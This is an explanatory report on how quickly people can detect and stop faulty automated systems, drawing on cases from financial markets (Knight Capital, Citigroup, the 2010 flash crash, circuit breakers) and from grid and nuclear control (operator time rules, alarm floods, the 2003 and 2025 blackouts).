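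They attribute many of the events to brief shortages of liquidity, when there are so few standing offers near the current price that an ordinary order can move it a long way. Spreads widened before the events began, and the largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. The events were most common just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers.

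This explanation fits the evidence well, but it doesn't account for why the offers disappeared. Henrichs and colleagues argue that the mix of traders doesn't matter because people and programs can both cancel offers, though they don't rule out other mechanisms. Their data didn't identify the traders, so fast programs may still have caused some of the shortages by withdrawing offers all at once.

Dividing the number of events by the number of stocks and years allows a rough comparison over time.

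| Period | Stocks | Events | Events per stock per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 and 2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 | Braun and colleagues |
| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 | Henrichs and colleagues |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 | Henrichs and colleagues |
| 2021, without the 444 American Airlines events | 100 | 1,017 | 10.2 | Henrichs and colleagues |

The rate stayed about the same between 2008 and 2014, even though trading became much faster, which suggests that machine speed was not the main cause. The comparison is loose, because the stocks differ and the financial crisis raised the earlier figure. But the events seem to follow market stress more closely than speed. The four months that Golub and colleagues chose, most of them during the crisis, contained more than a quarter of all the events reported from 2006 to 2011.

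Speed still matters because it leaves people no time to respond to a shortage of offers, whatever caused it. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after one more trade, but about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the price change even after 100 trades. Golub and colleagues found that the average spread across exchanges rose from 0.24% in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after, so investors who arrived later also paid more.

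An investor can reduce the danger by setting the worst price an order may accept. Batch auctions might also help. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues predicted that these auctions would attract more standing offers and so make such events less likely. That would follow if shortages of offers are the main cause, but the prediction still needs testing in a real market.

Ultrafast events usually affect one stock and end within a second or two. The crash of 6 May 2010 and the failure of Knight Capital's trading program in 2012 lasted minutes, long enough for people to try to intervene.

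## What happens when people must stop a faulty trading system?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order system. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop the faulty orders. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

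### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The faulty system was a router that followed fixed rules. It split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

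In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code used a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter to stop it.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy those shares back.

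The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but stopping a minute earlier would not necessarily have saved $10 million. Knight lost the money on positions it then had to unwind, and a large position usually costs more per share to unwind because the trading itself moves the price. If the loss grew with the square of the time the fault lasted, the first minute would have cost about $0.2 million and the last about $20 million, and stopping halfway would have saved three-quarters of the total. The rate of faulty trading also changed during the morning because one attempted repair made the problem worse.

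Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Decision latency was about 45 minutes measured from the first bad trade and well over two hours measured from the first email.

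Senior employees soon saw large positions building up at the opening, but their main risk display sounded no alarm. It also didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The display fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning.

The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, when the positions were about 3% of their final size. Knight did have automatic stops of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

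Staff found it much harder to diagnose the problem than to notice it. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

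Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, so staff didn't need to diagnose the fault first. If they had disconnected it after two minutes, Knight would have had about $300 million of unwanted positions, assuming these built up at the average rate. That is less than 5% of the final total. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers, but this would probably have cost far less than the faulty orders did. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect the router.

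A faster reaction would therefore have made little difference unless it led to a quicker decision to disconnect. The SEC's order gives no times for the repair attempts, so we can't divide the 45 minutes exactly between diagnosis and hesitation. But the missing controls explain most of the damage, because an automatic limit would have triggered before anyone could diagnose the fault. The SEC also concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode.

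Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### Citigroup's overridden warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business overrode warnings about a mistaken order. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the business a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an unusually precise timeline of the incident.

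| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader starts entering an order to sell $58 million of European shares |
| 08:56 | A window shows 711 warnings, and the trader overrides those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 | The trading algorithm starts handling the orders |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position on a risk display |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
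| 09:31 | A monitoring team emails colleagues about the problem |

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then looked at a field that should have shown the total value. A price feed had failed, and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign.

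The window of warnings showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through the rest. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the others were soft. One soft warning should have shown the value of the whole order, but because the feed had failed, it showed only that the value was unavailable. A second window then showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

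This resembles Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved dangerous commands that appeared among routine prompts. In both cases the person could have refused but decided quickly. A slower decision would probably have been better here, though a clearer warning might have helped without slowing anyone down.

Once trading began, the trader took about ten minutes to notice the mistake and about three and a half more to cancel the order. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in that time, an average of about $100 million a minute, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within the first five minutes.

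The people whose job was to watch for such mistakes didn't help. The usual monitoring desk was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another team eight minutes before the warnings appeared. The covering team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. When the market fell, the covering team phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, and didn't at first suspect their own firm. Software for a separate monitoring team filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and nobody replied.

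Automatic controls did far more, blocking or suspending about 94% of the mistaken $444 billion. Orders worth $189 billion reached an algorithm that followed a fixed rule, dividing each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The slow schedule gave people more time to catch the error, and less than 1% of the $189 billion had traded when the trader cancelled.

The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident entirely. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the error. It also tightened a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

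In an earlier incident described in the PRA's notice, staff fixed only part of a problem before a deadline, and the partial fix led to a loss. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase and split it in two, but only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had ended. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares and sold none, which pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

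The software listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency, so staff dealt with them in sequence. Faster work might have saved this trade, because the auction had a fixed closing time. Software that split large orders automatically, or recognised that the two orders belonged together, might also have saved it.

### Limits, alerts and kill switches

Firms and exchanges use several kinds of control, and only some of them have to wait for a person.

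| Control | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large or badly priced, or that would take the firm past a total limit | The order, before it reaches the exchange |
| Alert | Unusual trading | Nothing, until a person acts |
| Kill switch | A person, or a preset limit | One firm's orders that have not yet traded |
| Circuit breaker | A price move that is too large or too fast | Everyone's trading in a share or a whole market |

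A pre-trade limit is a human decision made in advance. Its weakness is that someone must choose the right number and keep it up to date. A limit set too low blocks good orders, and staff may get used to raising or overriding it, while one set too high lets serious mistakes through. Citigroup's main hard block on individual shares was $2 billion at the time of the error, and the bank later cut it to $250 million.

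A kill switch can stop a system before anyone knows what is wrong, but it can't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after two minutes, it would still have had to sell or buy back whatever the router had traded. An immediate stop can also leave a firm exposed if only one side of a paired trade is complete, as in Citigroup's 2018 incident. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand when holding a partial position is less dangerous than letting the system continue.

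The systems at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules. The case for stopping a system before diagnosing the fault is probably stronger for a learned trading program, because there may be no faulty line of code to find.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Most of the rule, adopted in November 2010, was in force more than a year before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but their review mostly checked that existing controls worked and didn't look for missing ones. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule.

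The EU's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. Its monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. The companion standard for exchanges and other trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, has the same five-second limit.

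The five seconds cover only the alert. On average, Knight's router made about 7,400 trades in that time and added about $12 million to its unwanted positions. A person would then have to read the alert, believe it and decide what to do, with no fixed deadline. The regulation's *General Organisational Requirements* address part of this delay by requiring compliance staff either to have access to the kill switch or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency communication channels, including those for use outside trading hours.

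Citigroup's error happened under rules of this kind, which the UK had kept after leaving the EU. Its system produced alerts within seconds of the orders arriving, and the trader could cancel the orders. But the covering team did not recognise the problem as theirs, and a rule about the speed of alerts could not ensure that they would.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight and Citigroup could each end the problem by cancelling their own orders. On 6 May 2010 many firms were selling at once, so stopping the fall required a control that covered the whole market. The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, with no economic news to explain the fall, and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

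Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the day of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of trading records. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

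At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with traders already nervous, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its sales target each minute was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so the people who set it up had decided in advance to let it sell into a falling market. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute was 900, and if panic raised the volume to 30,000, the target rose to 2,700.

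By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors making lasting sales, including this fund, had sold over 80,000, while those making lasting purchases had bought only about 50,000. Traders who buy and quickly resell could not absorb the difference; Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

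At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its rules required this when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price outside a permitted range of six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction like the one it holds at the start of each day. The price stabilised, soon began to rise and by 3:08 was nearly back to its level before the fall.

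The fund's program continued selling until 2:51, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings in the trade publication FOW. The market recovered while the program was still running, so stopping it wasn't essential to the recovery. A minimum price for its sales might still have reduced the fall.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures market had started to recover. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. These investors had also decided in advance, without setting a lowest acceptable price.

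### Did the five-second pause end the crash?

The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before it and began to recover almost immediately afterwards. The official report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well. CME's chief executive said it had helped attract buyers, according to Euromoney's *FX news*, though he was defending his own exchange.

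But a single crash can't show what would have happened without the pause. Bargain hunters might have arrived anyway, because prices had already fallen far enough to attract them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, propose another explanation, which involves faulty market data.

One study examined SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini. Around the start of the crash, some SPY trades began to appear in the public record with growing delays. Anyone relying on the record could have mistaken old prices for current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking these trades as late, and the recovery began soon afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn their offers because they couldn't trust the prices, then returned when the labels made the problem visible.

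The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and accept that the frantic trading may have caused the late reports. The data might also have caught up only because of the pause, in which case both contributed. The pause very probably helped, but how much is unknown.

Five seconds is more than 20 times a simple human reaction time, so a trader already watching could have cancelled an order or placed a new one. But it is far too short to investigate a 5% fall. Any benefit must therefore have come mostly from programs, from people making quick choices and from the reopening auction, which gathered buyers and sellers. The advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

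### The case for and against circuit breakers

A longer pause gives people time to check the news, correct a faulty program or decide to buy. The US had had circuit breakers for the whole market since the crash of October 1987, but *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* notes that they failed to stop the fall on 6 May 2010. After that crash, US exchanges introduced breakers for individual shares. In the first version, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (Moise, 2023, *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*).

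The effect of a pause depends on what happens during it as well as on its length. Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott (2013), in *Market microstructure design and flash crashes*, simulated a market in which an average of 100 random buy orders and 100 random sell orders arrived each second. They caused a crash with one very large sell order and compared several remedies. Repeated auctions worked best. When the market held an auction every second, offers to buy took about 75 seconds to recover fully, compared with 140 under continuous trading.

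A halt that collected orders and ended in a single auction, like CME's pause, also let offers build up again. But in the simulation, prices varied more after a single auction than after a series of auctions, because continuous trading resumed before the market had fully recovered. A halt during which nobody can place orders gives people time to think but doesn't let offers build up again.

Brewer and colleagues also simulated a crash with a lasting cause, in which sellers' and buyers' valuations fell and half the buyers disappeared. This lowered the right price, so they concluded that trying to reverse the fall would only delay the adjustment. An automatic breaker pauses trading in response to the size and speed of a price move, which can be the same whether the cause is a faulty program or bad news. People can use the pause to find out which it was, but those who need to sell after bad news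 have to wait.

Another objection is that circuit breakers hasten the selling they are supposed to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose trading will halt after a 10% fall and the price is already down 8%. Someone who had planned to sell in an hour may sell now for fear of being unable to later. If enough people do this, their selling causes the halt.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two of the breaker's first four trading days, each time falling the last 2% within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the breaker. The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect, and the small gap between the limits probably strengthened the effect. But investors also had economic reasons to sell that week, so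 some of the fall would have happened anyway.

The magnet effect is difficult to measure because prices that are already falling quickly tend to reach a limit whether or not the limit attracts them. Brewer and colleagues' simulation can't show whether the effect exists either, because its traders placed the same orders whatever the rules were. The effect is plausible, especially for long halts when everyone can see the price approaching the limit. People have less reason to rush to trade before a five-second pause, because they lose little by waiting.

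Halting only one market can also move the problem to others. Brewer and colleagues cite simulations by Lee, Cheng and Koh, who warn that slowing one venue may drive traders to others and recommend that venues coordinate. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the 2010 crash was worse because traders stopped linking prices across markets. These traders normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, so buyers in one market help support prices in another. Pausing only futures trading interrupts that link, but a five-second pause does so only briefly.

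Circuit breakers are also a poor substitute for a firm's own limits. Knight's faulty router traded 154 stocks, and the SEC identified 37 in which the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. In most of the others, a breaker set at 10% would probably not have stopped the router.

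## What does industrial control show about people and deadlines?

Electricity grids and process plants have long relied on machines that act faster than people. Engineers divide the work by time, so protection devices act in fractions of a second, automatic controllers over seconds, and operators over minutes. Nearly all of the automatic equipment follows fixed rules.

### Dividing the work by time

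Suppose lightning strikes a high-voltage line and current starts flowing to the ground. A protective relay, which measures the line's current and voltage, detects the fault and opens a switch at each end, usually within about a tenth of a second. Months earlier, an engineer decided which conditions would trigger the relay by choosing its settings.

If a power station fails, the grid has more demand than supply and its frequency drops below the normal 50 cycles a second (60 in North America). Automatic controllers at other stations then raise their output. This extra output, the first reserve, must be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe. If the frequency still falls to about 49, relays begin cutting off customers in stages (load shedding) to save the rest of the grid. Operators deal with any problems these automatic responses leave unresolved.

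| Time available | Power grid | Nuclear or chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Relays disconnect faulty lines and shed load | Protection systems trigger a shutdown |
| Seconds to a minute | Power stations adjust their output | Controllers correct pressure and temperature, and backup pumps start |
| Minutes to half an hour | Operators reroute power | Operators diagnose faults and answer alarms |
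| Hours | Operators start more power stations | Staff repair or replace equipment |

### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators have been the most explicit about when a safety design can start to rely on an operator. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers roughly the first 30 minutes after an indication that a plant needs protection. During that time, the safety case shouldn't depend on an operator to start, adjust or switch off a safety system. Operators may act sooner, but the designer can't rely on them to do so.

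For many kinds of accident, South Korean licensing analyses assume that operators first act 30 minutes after the accident begins. The British rule counts 30 minutes from the first indication instead, so if that indication takes five minutes to appear, operators have until minute 35.

Assuming that nobody acts for half an hour makes common, mild faults look worse in the analysis than they would be with a competent crew. This reduces the calculated safety margin and may lead designers to add equipment they don't need.

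In the US approach, the time allowed for operators to act depends on the type of accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) gave designers a test for whether an operator could perform an action. If the action was needed before the required minimum time had passed, the designer had to automate it or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these minimums as simple rules for early design work, with deliberately cautious margins. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions.

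NRC's *Item B-17* records a 1978 proposal to go further by setting time criteria that would have forced plants to automate some of their operators' tasks. To estimate the benefit, staff assumed that an automatic safety control fails once in 10,000 demands, while a trained operator fails once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. Under these assumptions, automating an action makes failure 100 times less likely in the early period but only ten times less likely later.

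The staff estimated the cost at $72 million for 143 plants, and the benefit at less than one core meltdown avoided per two million years of reactor operation. They warned that the ratio of benefit to cost could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements, because plants had by then improved training, simulators and emergency procedures. The new procedures were based on symptoms, so operators could follow them to respond to falling pressure, for example, before anyone had worked out the cause. This shortens the slowest part of decision latency. Knight Capital's staff had no such procedure for their faulty router.

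A waiting period can also protect a plant from hasty operators. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling water started automatically. Within five minutes the operators cut it back, because a misleading level reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. The reactor was actually short of water, and about half the core melted. The operators would have done better to leave the automatic system running while they worked out what was happening.

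### Reading a time-reliability curve

A time-reliability curve shows the chance that a crew still hasn't responded correctly after a given time. The best-known curve is in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC, and covers a control room crew diagnosing a single abnormal event.

| Time since the warning | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
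| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a cooling pump fails, the reactor needs another source of water within 25 minutes, and opening the right valve takes five. The crew has 20 minutes to diagnose the problem, so the table gives a 1 in 100 chance of failure. If the alarm sounds ten minutes late, the crew has only ten minutes and the chance rises to 1 in 10. With 30 minutes, it would fall to 1 in 1,000. Beyond that, extra time helps less, and lowering the chance to 1 in 10,000 takes another 30 minutes.

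These figures are very uncertain. Swain and Guttmann based them mainly on expert judgement and gave the 20-minute figure an uncertainty factor of ten, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

The Human Cognitive Reliability model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic published in 1984, adjusts the curve to the task. It measures the available time *t* in multiples of the median crew's time, *T*½:

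$$P(\text{no response by } t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t/T_{1/2} - \gamma}{\eta}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

For a crew following a written rule, *β* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.6 and *η* is 0.601. If the median response time is five minutes and the crew has 15 minutes, *t*/*T*½ is 3 and the chance that the crew doesn't respond in time is about 3%. For the same times, the model's constants for other kinds of task give about 0.03% for a well-practised response and 8% for a problem the crew has to reason out from scratch. The median is five minutes in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long the slower crews take.

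Later experiments with crews in plant simulators didn't support these three categories, and many analysts switched to log-normal curves like those the NRC uses to calculate miss probability. The evidence has supported the general shape better than the constants.

For chemical plants, analysts usually make the cruder assumption that an operator with enough time and a clear alarm fails to prevent an accident one time in ten. If a dangerous fault occurs once every ten years, this operator reduces the expected accidents to one per century. The international standard IEC 61511 doesn't let analysts claim more than this tenfold reduction if the alarm runs on the plant's ordinary control system. If the operator doesn't have enough time, as in Akintoye and Harrow's para-xylene plant, analysts can't claim any reduction.

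### Too many alarms

All these allowances assume that the operator notices the alarm and can attend to it. The usual limits on the number of alarms come from the US standard ISA-18.2 and from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), *Alarm Systems*, now in its fourth edition (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with the numbers in real plants.

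| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Alarms still active, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The recommended daily average is one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, lists looser typical targets of up to 288 alarms a day per operator, with action required above 432. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

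At the power industry's peak alarm rate, about 350 alarms arrive in ten minutes, or one every 1.7 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds for each, they can deal with 20 in that time, and the rest would take another two and three-quarter hours. They would reach an important alarm near the end of the list too late to meet even a 30-minute time budget. The industry figures are at least 15 years old, and well-run plants may now do better.

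In July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed about five hours of disturbances that began with a lightning storm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes. For hours before that, liquid had been filling a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. The operators had enough time to diagnose the problem carefully, but they were relying on wrong information.

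### Ohio, August 2003

The same was true for most of the afternoon of 14 August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published the official account in 2004.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the company that supplied the Cleveland area. Its operators didn't know, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Neighbouring companies and power stations phoned to report odd readings, but the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The company's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted one of them, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. The operators finally reported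 the alarm failure at about 3:42, nearly an hour and a half after it happened.

By about 3:46, according to the task force, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout, but nobody did this. At 4:06 the overloaded line from Sammis to Star disconnected. Power surged onto other lines, which disconnected in turn, and the cascade was over by 4:13.

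FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the loss of the first line and the start of the cascade, after which nobody had time to do anything useful. Nearly all of the harmful delay was in detecting the problem, so a working alarm would have helped far more than a quicker operator. The investigators found that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would very probably have confined the outage to the Cleveland-Akron area, even if the operators had remained unaware of the problem.

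### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Operators in Spain were already working on a problem with the grid when it collapsed on 28 April 2025. About 55 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts investigated it.

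High voltage caused the blackout. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a grid's voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, as heavily loaded lines do. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Grid operators also control the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They connect these when the voltage is too high and disconnect them when it is too low.

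In the half hour before the blackout, voltage and power flows across the grid swung in two episodes, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. The swings lowered the voltage, so operators disconnected reactors. They also reconnected lines and cut exports, which damped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded. All three measures tended to raise the voltage once the swings had stopped.

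According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, staff began reconnecting reactors at 12:22. They also asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start, and the blackout was ten minutes away.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly as large wind and solar plants reduce output |
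| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW more disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the blackout is complete |

The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the rapid voltage rise and 27 seconds from the loss of the transformer. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next one to disconnect.

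### Which controls had to wait for a person?

Gouverneur, in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, lists three manual ways to control voltage: connecting or disconnecting lines, doing the same with reactors and capacitors, and changing transformer settings. The reactors mattered most on the day of the blackout. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to the expert panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators couldn't connect the rest in time because each manual switching operation took time to process.

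Most of the automatic controls failed too. Conventional power stations adjust their reactive power automatically, but several absorbed less than 75% of what the rules required. Spain's wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less as their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Bialek adds that many transformers were also too slow because they have deliberate delays to prevent wear. Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and the amount they received, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026).

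Human latency was therefore one cause among several, and its share is hard to isolate. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The idle reactors were such a reserve, so switching them automatically would probably have helped. France already does this with about half of its reactors. In Sweden in 2022, automatic schemes switched 35 devices during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. But more reactive power from the conventional stations could also have prevented the blackout, even with the reactors still under manual control. Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasises this result and denies any fault.

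The Swedish example comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have an interest in directing attention to the grid operator, but its account of the control room is still useful. That morning, operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Control room software that checks whether a grid is safe typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch equipment this fast are acting on an outdated assessment. EPRI doesn't know which tools the Spanish control room had, but the problem would arise with any software that runs at such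 intervals.

Acting earlier might have helped more than acting faster. EPRI notes that high voltage had already disconnected some large customers at around 10:30. If operators had ordered the gas-fired plant then, it would have been running by noon, assuming it needed the same hour and a half to start. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, operators discussed the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and mentioned the market's price ranking as an obstacle to getting more. An even earlier chance came the night before, when one such plant became unavailable and nobody replaced it. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, disputes that the morning gave any warning and maintains that nothing significant happened before noon. EPRI's account implies that operators had two hours or more to act, while Red Eléctrica's implies half an hour at most.

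Spain has since been moving voltage control from people to machines. Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 the grid operator had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to help control voltage, out of 32.5 that could do so. The panel was more cautious about reactors. It recommended detailed study of automatic switching and a common European approach where appropriate, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

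### When automatic protection makes things worse

Both blackouts spread through protection devices that acted in a fraction of a second or a few seconds, and some of them shouldn't have acted at all.

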